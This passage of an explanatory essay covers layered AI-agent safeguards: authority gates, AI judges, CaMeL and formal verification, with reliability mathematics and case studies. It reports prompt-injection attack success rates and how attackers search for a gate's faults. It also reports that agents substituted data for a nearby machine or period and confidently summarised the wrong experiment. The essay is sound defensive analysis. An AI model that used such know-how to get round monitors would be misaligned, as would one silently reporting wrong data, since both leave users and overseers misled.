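| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
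| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. These three techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but combining them reduces risk much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, and Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. However, they know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, so this combination is still only a proposal. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. Yang's test supports this, since the rules caught more of what three judges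 had missed than a better fourth judge did.

The table simplifies the reasoning behind it. Dung and Mai write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion after all, and they count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. The cost column also differs from the others, because a technique that nobody will pay for goes unused rather than failing in use.

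A shared "yes" means only that the same condition could defeat both techniques. In the nuclear records, a shared cause disabled every component in only 8 per cent of events, and nobody has comparable figures for alignment techniques. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is at about the stage offshore engineering was at before Hauge and colleagues read the maintenance notifications, when most beta factors came from expert opinion. Those opinions were too optimistic by a factor of two or more, which is a reason to be cautious about optimistic guesses in alignment.

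Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, though they consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques they included. An authority gate would do well in their table. A fixed program can't collude with a model or fake good behaviour, and it doesn't have to judge whether an answer is right. It would probably get a "yes" for cost, which counts against it, because a gate narrow enough to check makes the agent less useful. But the gate would do well partly because most of the columns describe ways in which learned systems go wrong. No column covers a wrong rule or a bug in the operating system, which are the failures to expect from a gate.

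### When trust in one layer weakens another

In the cases so far, a single cause disabled both layers. A layer can also fail because people trust another one. In a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that when a nuclear site adds guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. He also warned that the extra guards may include a traitor.

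Something like the last of these happened before Challenger's launch. Engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching in such cold weather. The company's managers overruled them and wrote to NASA that if the first O-ring did not seat, the second would.

Ariane's designers had each navigation unit shut itself down after any error. This is sensible if errors come from random hardware faults and a healthy backup is available. Lions attributes the decision to the programme's habit of considering only such faults. The board judged that the shutdown was what finally proved fatal, and that the units could have carried on with their best estimates. The project had also left the real units out of its full-flight simulations. The board thought it was risky to assume that separate tests and earlier use on Ariane 4 had shown that the units would work.

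The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, went further and omitted a layer of protection. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, separate devices that stopped the beam if the machine was in a dangerous state. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection. The manufacturer's safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with 27 programs, later investigated the accidents with Clark Turner. They report that the Therac-20 had one of the same bugs, which had only blown fuses on that machine.

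An office could repeat the mistake by buying a gate sold with a guarantee and then cancelling the judge. It could also keep the judge but let the assistant read many more private files, because it expects the gate to stop anything bad from leaving. Bhattarai and Vu recommend keeping the other layers, but a customer who has paid for a guarantee has less reason to follow that advice.

These examples are all accidents, however, and investigators rarely write up the days when a backup worked. The examples show that misplaced trust can undo a layer of protection, but not how often it does. Correlated layers are usually still worth having. With a beta factor of 12 per cent, a second shutdown valve prevents almost nine in ten of the failures that a single valve would allow. Even with fire dampers, where the beta factor is 20 per cent, a second damper cuts failures to about a fifth. For the second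 shutdown valve to do more harm than good, people's trust in it would have to make each valve roughly eight times as likely to fail. That is possible, especially if people stop testing the valves, but it would take serious neglect.

A blown fuse on the Therac-20 could mean that the software had made a mistake. The scientist's office can get the same kind of warning by logging every bad email that the gate approves and the judge then stops, and finding out each time why the gate approved it.

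## Estimating the chance that a guarantee is false

If that log stays empty, the gate may be sound, or it may have a fault that no email has triggered yet. Littlewood and Rushby studied this kind of doubt after one of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. Its reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought that much software could be free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in a thousand demands (occasions when the system has to act). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

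The two systems need different numbers. For the complicated one, Littlewood and Rushby use the probability *p* that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For the simple one, they use its probability of imperfection *q*, which is the chance that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The scientist's AI judge is like the first and the gate is like the second. A demand here is an email addressed to someone outside the project. (The gate was never meant to stop harmful emails to project members, so the judge has to deal with those alone.)

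"Perfect" means only that the gate never fails in this way, regardless of its written specification. A gate with a valid proof is still imperfect if its list includes Dana, who has left the project.

### Why the two probabilities can be multiplied

A bad email gets out only if the judge and the gate both miss it. That can't happen if the judge catches the email, and it can't happen if the gate is perfect. The only dangerous case is the one in which the judge misses the email and the gate is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect gate, namely that it misses every email the judge misses. This gives

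P(both miss) ≤ P(judge misses and gate is imperfect)

= P(judge misses, given that the gate is imperfect) × P(gate is imperfect)

= *p* × *q*

The last step holds because whether the gate has a fault somewhere doesn't depend on the email, so learning that it has one doesn't change the chance that the judge will miss this particular email. With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, at most one bad email in a thousand gets past both.

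This calculation assumes much less than the similar-looking multiplication that Eckhardt and Lee showed to be wrong. Multiplying two miss rates requires assuming that emails which are hard for the judge are no harder than usual for the gate. The new bound doesn't need that assumption, because it already treats a flawed gate as failing on exactly the emails that the judge misses. As a result, the bound may be far too pessimistic.

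Not needing to assume independence is an advantage, because testing can hardly ever establish it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

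This method doesn't work for two AI judges. Each surely misses something, so the second judge's *q* is 1 and the bound is no better than the first judge's miss rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, likewise use the simple product only in special cases where one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect.

### Doubts about both layers at once

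In practice an assessor can only estimate *p* and *q*, and the two estimates may be linked. If the judge does badly in tests, the assessor may wonder whether the office understood its own rules, and so trust the gate less too.

Suppose the assessor thinks the office is equally likely to have understood the rules well or badly, with *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.002 if well, and *p* = 0.15 and *q* = 0.018 if badly. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 0.0014, 40 per cent more than the product of the averages.

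Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from worries about something the two layers share, such as a sensor or an interpretation of the requirements. They therefore gather these worries into one number, *C*, and again assume the worst. With probability *C*, there is a shared mistake so bad that the judge misses every bad email and the gate does too. The bound becomes

P(both miss) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*

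If *C* is 0.5 per cent, then with the same *p* and *q* as before the bound is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.006. The shared doubt makes up five sixths of the total. Cutting the gate's probability of imperfection to a tenth would lower the bound only from 0.6 to 0.51 per cent, while halving the shared doubt would lower it to 0.35 per cent. An office in this position should spend its next week checking who is on the project rather than proving more theorems about the gate.

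An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 illustrates such a doubt. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that seemed healthier controlled the pumps. Both had known faults, and the fault in the "healthier" one kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure of both the control system and its alarm to one flawed idea of what counts as healthy.

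For a well-designed safety system, they suggest *C* = 0.00001, *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, which gives a bound of about 0.00002, half of it from shared doubt. Their value for *C* follows British nuclear guidance, which recommends that assessors claim no less than one in 100,000 for shared causes, however good the evidence looks. Reactor designers justify that figure with years of analysis. In an office where one person writes both the address list and the judge's instructions, 0.5 per cent may be too low. On the other hand, the bound treats every shared mistake as a total failure, whereas the mistake about Dana's address affects only emails to Dana.

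### Risk that accumulates and risk that doesn't

The bound applies to a single email. Gates and filters differ most in their chance of handling many emails without a failure, which Littlewood and Rushby leave aside.

A learned filter that misses one bad email in 1,000 has a miss rate of *p* = 0.001. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A gate with a 1 per cent chance of being flawed (*q* = 0.01) never fails if it's sound, so the chance that it fails at least once can't exceed 1 per cent, however many attempts there are. When the gate works alongside a judge with a miss rate of *p* = 0.1, the chance that both miss the same email at least once is at most *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*).

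| Bad emails attempted | Filter, *p* = 0.001 | Gate alone, *q* = 0.01 | Gate and judge, *q* = 0.01, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | at most 1% | at most 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | at most 1% | at most 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | at most 1% | at most 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | at most 1% | at most 1.0% |

The filter has the same chance of failing on one email as the gate and judge together, one in 1,000. After 10,000 emails, the filter has almost certainly failed, while the pair has at most a 1 per cent chance of having failed. Treating the pair's one in 1,000 as an independent chance of failure on each email would give the filter's answer, which is too high for the pair by a factor of 100. A shared doubt of 0.5 per cent would raise the pair's 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

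The table also shows that the filter is safer than the gate alone for about the first ten attempts. The judge cuts the risk tenfold for a single email but barely reduces it over 10,000 emails, because a judge that misses one in ten will eventually miss an email that a flawed gate also lets through.

Over the whole period, the filter leaks ten emails on average and the pair leaks at most ten. The pair leaks only if the gate is flawed, which is unlikely. This makes the pair much better if the first leak does most of the damage, as when the email contains the key to the scientist's other machines. If every leak does the same small amount of harm, the two are about equally good.

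All of this holds only if nothing changes. Suppose the office updates the gate every week, and each version has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a new fault. Over a year there are 53 versions, counting the original, and the chance that at least one has a fault is 41 per cent. If each version's chance is 0.1 per cent, that falls to about 5 per cent. The risk therefore accumulates with the number of updates rather than the number of emails.

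Repairs count as updates too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the original. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without it failing. A proof tool can now recheck the gate's code in seconds, but it doesn't recheck the parser or the list.

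A guarantee can become false even if nobody changes the gate's code. If someone gives the assistant access to a calendar, a rule that covers only email becomes incomplete. When Dana leaves the office, a correct list that includes Dana becomes wrong. If the office forgets to remove one leaver in a hundred, there is an 18 per cent chance that the list will have been wrong at some point after twenty departures. An assessor who estimates a 1 per cent chance that a guarantee is false should therefore date the estimate and list the tools and people it covers.

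### What tests can show

Suppose the office sends *n* randomly chosen bad emails to the gate, and the gate stops them all. If the gate's true miss rate were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*. The office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*, or three in 10,000 after 10,000 tests.

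A gate that missed three in 10,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 10,000. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the miss rate must be about one in a million, and showing this takes about three million tests without a miss.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating how likely a program is to keep running without failure. If someone knows only that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To be 99 per cent sure that it will survive the next 10,000 hours, they would need to have seen it run for 990,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who is very confident in a critical program must have got most of that confidence from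 something other than testing.

Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about ten billion hours on average, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because the common bugs turn up early and each later one takes longer to find.

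They mention an exception for systems that handle few requests and can be tested quickly, and an email gate fits it quite well. Engineers can run a lifetime of requests through such a system in a short time. At one request a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same one-in-a-billion target would take 16 days. A computer can check three million email addresses against a list in minutes.

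So computing time is no longer the main obstacle for a gate like the scientist's. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument and accept that faster computers make very extensive testing possible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides if each answer was right, can be trusted. If the office's tests take the right answers from the list that still includes Dana, three million tests will pass without revealing the error. The 106 million runs against *lean-zip* had a related weakness, because fuzzers detect crashes more easily than wrong answers.

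The test emails must also resemble the ones that will arrive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Random testing would almost never find such a fault, but this hardly matters for ordinary users, who would almost never encounter it either.

### An attacker who looks for the flaw

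Someone who wants the scientist's private files will search for faults deliberately. A person who reads the gate's code and tries odd addresses may need only an afternoon to find a fault that ordinary use triggers once in 5,000 years, and can then exploit it every time.

For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is likely to be inadequate when people are actively trying to break a system, since an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users got around its precautions within a day of release.

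An attacker could raise one of the two numbers in Littlewood and Rushby's bound, the judge's miss rate *p*, which is an average over ordinary bad emails. If the attacker can find emails that the judge nearly always misses, *p* is close to 1 for those emails, and the bound rises from 0.001 to nearly 0.01. Multiplying the two numbers is also no longer valid, because it assumes that the gate's fault is unrelated to the email, and an attacker who has found the fault chooses emails to fit it. If the fault concerns calendar invitations, the relevant miss rate is the judge's rate on bad invitations, which may be much higher than its rate on bad emails in general.

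The gate's *q* is much more reliable against a skilled attacker, because an attacker can't find a fault in a gate that has none. The chance that the gate fails during the period is *q* × *s*, where *s* is the chance that someone triggers an existing fault. Since *s* can't exceed 1, the risk can't exceed *q*, however skilled the attacker. This limit is the best argument for using a gate against a capable attacker. A gate can look safer than it is while nobody is trying hard to break it, because *s* is still small.

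AI systems that find bugs change both factors. Suppose *q* is 1 per cent and attackers without such tools have a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing fault within a year. The yearly risk is then 0.1 per cent. If AI raises their chance to 90 per cent, the risk rises to 0.9 per cent, even though the gate has not changed.

But the office can search first. If its tool would find an existing fault 80 per cent of the time and finds none, the chance that the gate is flawed falls to 0.2 per cent. Even if attackers then found every remaining fault, the risk would be 0.2 per cent, far below 0.9 per cent but still twice what it was before anyone had the tools. The remaining faults are also the ones the tool tends to miss, so attackers with the same tool would probably miss many of them too, at least until a better tool comes out.

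An agent working for the defence found the fault in Lean's runtime in April 2026, and the fix reached everyone who updated. Anyone who didn't update was worse off, because the published fix showed attackers where to look. Small gates favour the defender, who can search one page of code with every new model before attackers do. This advantage shrinks as the trusted base grows, since an office can't search a whole operating system.

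The 80 per cent figure needs evidence. Anderson's panel held that when attackers fail to break a system, its security is unknown, which is right if we don't know how good the attackers are. Planting faults in the gate, as Ghanem proposes, would give a rough and probably optimistic figure.

### Other ways to put a probability on a guarantee

Littlewood and Rushby also describe a method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, which they sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the judge's *p* is below 0.1, and 90 per cent confident that the gate's *q* is below 0.01. The assessor can then be at least 85 per cent confident that the chance of both missing a random bad email is below 0.001. The method doesn't assume that the two doubts are unrelated, so it needs no separate *C*. But it leaves up to a 15 per cent chance that the claim is false,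 and doesn't show how bad things would be in that case.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proof that an AI system meets its specification, a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. All three are no more reliable than the world model they are based on.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) starts from the stages of an agent's work and gives each layer of protection a contract. Under the contract, if an assumption holds, the layer delivers a guarantee with a stated probability. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

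Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot in a care home. Before it sets off, the first layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's policies. The second checks whether the robot is certified to act in the current conditions, such as the lighting in a corridor. The third limits its speed and force as it moves. The researchers argue that no single layer could do all three jobs, because the information each job needs becomes available at a different time.

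The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. With illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the layers fail 5, 10 and 8 per cent of the time. At worst these failures never overlap and add up to 23 per cent, so the robot is safe at least 77 per cent of the time. A more exact method multiplies the probability that the first layer holds by the probability that the second holds given the first, and then by the probability that the third holds given the first two. These conditional probabilities are higher if the early checks remove plans that would have made the later layers fail. If they are 0.94 and 0.96, the probability that all three layers hold is 0.857.

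Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It is presented as a better lower limit, but it is an upper limit because it adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together without subtracting the chance that all three do. In the paper's example, it gives 0.830, while the exact formula gives 0.826 from the same inputs.

This arrangement needs every layer to work, whereas either the gate or the judge can stop a bad email alone. Even the better figure of 0.857 is lower than that of any single layer, because each layer does a job that the others can't. When shared causes make failures overlap, a system that needs every layer fails less often, while a system that needs only one layer fails more often.

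Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification rather than certificates ready for use. An agent's steps depend on one another, so standard statistics don't apply directly, and each change to the underlying model requires new estimates of the probabilities. The gate's *q* doesn't need a new estimate when the model changes, because the gate contains no model.

Their simplest bound is useful for estimating *q* itself. The gate's guarantee holds only if the rules are right, the code follows them, the software beneath it works and the assistant has no other way to send a message. If the assessor's doubts about these are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent respectively, *q* is at most their sum, 1 per cent, however the doubts are related. A proof that removed nine tenths of the doubt about whether the code follows the rules would lower this bound only to 0.82 per cent.

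### Is *q* only a guess?

An obvious objection to the 1 per cent figure is that somebody made it up. Littlewood and Rushby almost concede this. They think values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible, but the idea was new when they wrote, and they add that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice". Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that it would be hard to assign a probability to a proof being wrong. In 2011 the two complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. They also report that some practitioners they respect oppose such numbers altogether, believing that they encourage people to delude themselves.

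A track record would help, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using experience with earlier, similar systems. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), by a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. Supporting a *q* of 1 per cent this way takes 98 earlier gates, all flawless. Nobody has such a record, and some of the 98 might have faults that hadn't shown up yet.

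Goldweber and colleagues found specification mistakes in all six verified systems they examined. Extending the formula to a method with no successes in six attempts gives a *q* of 87.5 per cent. That is too high for the scientist's gate, because those systems were far more complicated than a list of forty addresses, and some of the mistakes could not have caused a failure in the program as it stood. But anyone who claims 1 per cent must explain why their gate is so much better. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no such problems then. The gate's task, comparing an address with a list, is a very small and well-understood problem.

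A harder objection is that *q* leaves out part of what the office cares about. In May 1997 an American Airlines A300 was in a series of stalls when a monitoring system registered that it was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The readings were correct, but the designers had assumed that such readings could only be faulty data, so the system reset part of the electronics and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a time. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor had worked as designed and that the fault lay in the property it was monitoring. They argue that how well a rule fits its purpose varies from case to case, so it has to be measured as a rate and can't be part of a probability of perfection. "Is a member of the project" is a stand-in for "should see this file", but a colleague who should see most of the files may still be the wrong person for one of them, and a perfect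 gate would let that email through.

A seller who calls a gate "guaranteed" without estimating *q* is in effect claiming that *q* is zero, which is a much worse guess than an explicit estimate. The judge's *p* is no more reliable than an estimate of *q* once an attacker is choosing the emails.

How precisely the office needs to know *q* depends on the decision. A filter that misses one in 1,000 will almost certainly fail within 10,000 independent attempts, so a gate is less likely to fail at all, even if *q* is 50 per cent. If the filter missed only one in a million, its chance of failing would be about 1 per cent, and the choice would depend on whether *q* is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. The scientist also needs more than a guess at *q* when deciding whether to let the assistant read the login key at all. The easiest way to reduce *q* is to keep the key somewhere the assistant can't read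 it.

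## Whether total risk falls when failures move

If the scientist keeps the login key where the assistant can't read it, the key can't leak through an email, but a thief might find it there. Most safeguards likewise close one route to harm and leave or open others, so we should judge them by whether they lower the total risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a gate the assistant sends 20 private files a year to strangers and 5 to colleagues who shouldn't see them. With the gate, it sends none to strangers but still sends 5 to colleagues. The scientist, tired of refusals, also sends one file from a personal account to the wrong person. The total has fallen from 25 to 6, and five of those six would have happened anyway. The failures may look as if they have moved, because all six involve something the gate permits or doesn't cover. For the risk only to have moved, the gate would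 have had to cause about 20 new failures, or fewer that did as much damage.

We therefore need to compare the same job with and without the guarantee, with equal use and an equally hard search for failures. A list of where the bugs lie in a protected system isn't enough to show whether total risk fell. The comparison has to count failures from every cause and weight them by the damage they do. It should also record how much useful work gets done, because an assistant could avoid all leaks by sending nothing. No study does all of this, but several do much of it.

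### A verified compiler and ten ordinary ones

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces matches the source program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it alongside ten other compilers. They used a tool to generate random C programs that each had only one correct meaning, compiled each program with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another.

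Researchers testing C compilers found six wrong-code bugs in the part of CompCert that first processes the C source, which had not been proved correct. They also found two bugs caused by an incomplete description of a processor, and a handful of crashes. But in the middle part of the compiler, which rearranges programs to make them run faster, they found bugs in every other compiler they tested and none in CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of computer time testing CompCert, its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong-code bugs.

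This is good evidence that total risk fell. Ordinary compilers also need code to process the source, so the proof did not move the six bugs there from somewhere else. The proof did not cover that code, though CompCert's main developer later extended it to cover some of it.

The test favoured CompCert in one way, because the tool was designed mainly to find bugs in the middle part of a compiler, where CompCert has its proofs. Ordinary testing also greatly improved the compiler LLVM. The share of random programs that came out wrong fell from about 0.2 per cent in version 1.9 to 0.0002 per cent in version 2.8, although it rose to 7.5 per cent in between. Some of that fall is less impressive than it looks, because LLVM's developers were fixing bugs that this same tool had found. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that CompCert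 took about six person-years, so a stricter comparison would give an ordinary compiler six more person-years of testing.

The method would also miss a mistake that every compiler shared. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, an encouraging contrast with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. Yang's team suggests that compilers have different bugs because their internal designs are so different.

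*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviewed the bugs found by then. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last step, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. A few came closer to being failures that had moved, because CompCert's formal description was wrong about which processor registers certain instructions overwrite. This did no harm at the time, but a developer could have added an optimisation, proved it correct and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

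Monniaux and Boulmé put CompCert's bug count "many orders of magnitude below usual compilers". For the usual compilers, they cite *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM*, in which Sun, Le and colleagues examined about 50,000 bugs from more than a decade. GCC and LLVM have far more features and users than CompCert, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. The earlier test is better evidence because it gave every compiler the same kind of program.

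### Android's new code

A memory-safety flaw, like the overflow in Lean's runtime, lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The compiler for the programming language Rust prevents most such flaws by rejecting code that could cause them. Programmers can relax some of the checks in blocks marked "unsafe". These blocks make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust code and are part of the trusted base.

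Around 2019, Google began to favour memory-safe languages, including Rust, for new Android code. Google (2022) and Google (2024) give the number of memory-safety flaws and their share of all flaws, so we can calculate the number of other flaws.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (calculated) | Total (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 | about 293 |
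| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 151 | about 236 |
| 2024 (projected) | 36 | 24% | about 114 | about 150 |

By 2022 Android had 138 fewer memory-safety flaws a year but about 81 more flaws of other kinds, which offset more than half of the reduction. Rust may not have caused the increase, because Android was growing and people who look for flaws may turn to other kinds when one becomes scarce. By 2024 the other flaws had become less common again, and the total was about half its 2019 level.

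Weighting the flaws by severity makes even the 2022 figures look better. Memory-safety flaws were 36 per cent of that year's total but 86 per cent of the critical ones and 89 per cent of the remotely exploitable ones. Most of the flaws in Java code were logic errors, which are generally less severe. Replacing many memory-safety flaws with fewer logic errors is therefore a clear improvement.

Google also improved its testing tools and added other defences in these years, so Rust was not the only reason Android became safer. Old code also becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws. Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. But Android benefited from this only because programmers were adding less new unsafe code.

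Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of the total in 2025. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One flaw is weak evidence for a rate, but even if Google was lucky and should have expected five or six, the rate would be only about one per million. People have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but that can hardly explain most of a gap this large. Google caught the one Rust flaw before release, and a separate defence in Android's memory allocator would have stopped anyone from exploiting it.

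Better programmers could also explain the difference. Vander Stoep therefore compares changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. They withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. If Rust had replaced memory errors with other mistakes, we would expect the two rates to be closer, though developers may have widened the gap by using Rust for easier jobs. Rust changes also spent about 25 per cent less time in review, so this guarantee seems to have saved work.

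### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US military research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which put verified software, including the seL4 kernel, on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. When the programme began, professional attackers working for it could take over the vehicles remotely (DARPA, 2025). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes a later test in which attackers compromised some of the rebuilt helicopter's subsystems during flight but could not affect its safe operation.

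The attackers still sometimes succeeded, but only where they could do little harm. Counting break-ins would miss most of this improvement, so the comparison has to weight failures by the damage they do.

The result probably isn't due to a better team, since Boeing's own engineers did most of the rebuilding. But ordinary repairs may account for part of the gain, because the attackers reported weaknesses throughout the project for the developers to fix. The test also covered only one aircraft and produced no failure rate. Gernot (2021) announced on behalf of the team behind seL4 that hackers at the DEF CON conference in August 2021 had failed to defeat the programme's research drone.

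Teams in this field typically announce their own successes. Huang and colleagues surveyed more than 30 verified systems in real use, and for those that weren't public, they had to rely on interviews and on documents often written by the systems' authors.

### AI agents with and without the gate

With AI agents, researchers can switch a mechanism off and run the same attacks again. Xiang did this with a prototype that had five main mechanisms. The tests used 10,000 attempts to get past the gate, 5,000 tasks designed to divert the model to a different goal, and 3,000 messages, some containing threats. The tools were simulated, so the tests involved no real emails or payments.

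| Mechanism removed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9% |
| Fixed rules that can veto any action ("hard authorization") | 34.8% |
| Check that the action fits the type of request | 28.7% |
| Check for drift from the user's goal | 21.3% |
| Check on outgoing text | 12.5% |
| Labels that track where data came from | 9.1% |

The fixed rules made the largest difference, which supports the case for a gate. Xiang concludes from the table that no mechanism is enough without the others. The table also implies that the mechanisms overlap very little. When one is removed, the success rate rises above 3.9 per cent because of attacks that only that mechanism would have stopped, and the five increases add up to 86.9 percentage points. So out of 100 attacks, about 4 succeeded, 87 could be stopped by only one mechanism and 9 by two or more. A bug in one mechanism would therefore let through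 most of the attacks that it normally stops.

These numbers are not fully consistent. Removing the drift check gives 21.3 per cent here but 41.2 per cent in Xiang's separate test of drift, although the complete system scores 3.9 per cent in both. The attacks and the defence also have the same author, so the ranking of the mechanisms is more reliable than the exact rates.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) has a stronger design in one respect. Its test assumes the worst about the model by inserting the harmful action directly, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. Its percentages imply that enforcement fell short in 18 of 609 pairs of tasks and attacks. In 14 of those, the harmful action was of the same type as the one the user's task required. These are cases of harm through permitted actions, which tests rarely count. The gate did not move these 14 failures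 from elsewhere, since the same actions would have gone through without it.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets which tools the agent may use and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, reads web pages and other outside material. Ordinary software runs the program and can check each tool call against a policy.

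Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models, with the optional policies turned off. On average, 12.9 per cent succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when every agent had it. All the remaining successes occurred where one protected agent passed material to another. The researchers then built a version that also protects these handovers, and no attack succeeded against it. With 949 attempts per model, the true success rate for each could be as high as 0.4 per cent.

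The averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. No gate could have lowered GPT-5.5's rate in this test. *APPA* (2026) leaves out the test's underlying benchmark for the same reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't prove it is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model in a large trial. Researchers would need adaptive attacks to measure what a gate adds to the best models.

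### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarized CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks at "comparable task performance". Later measurements show larger losses in performance. On a set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In *AgentSys* (2026), which introduces a competing design, the older model GPT-4o-mini completed less than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a system similar to CaMeL completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7.

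CaMeL reduced successful attacks by a factor of more than 60, far more than it reduced useful work, so doing less work can't explain the result. If both had fallen by half, the agent would be no safer per task.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Some of these failures are more worrying than a refusal. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates in the request, so it returned data for a nearby machine or period. The agent in charge had already committed to its plan and could use the wrong data without noticing. The scientist might then receive a confidently worded summary of the wrong experiment. Here the safeguard added a new failure, which counts of successful attacks don't include.

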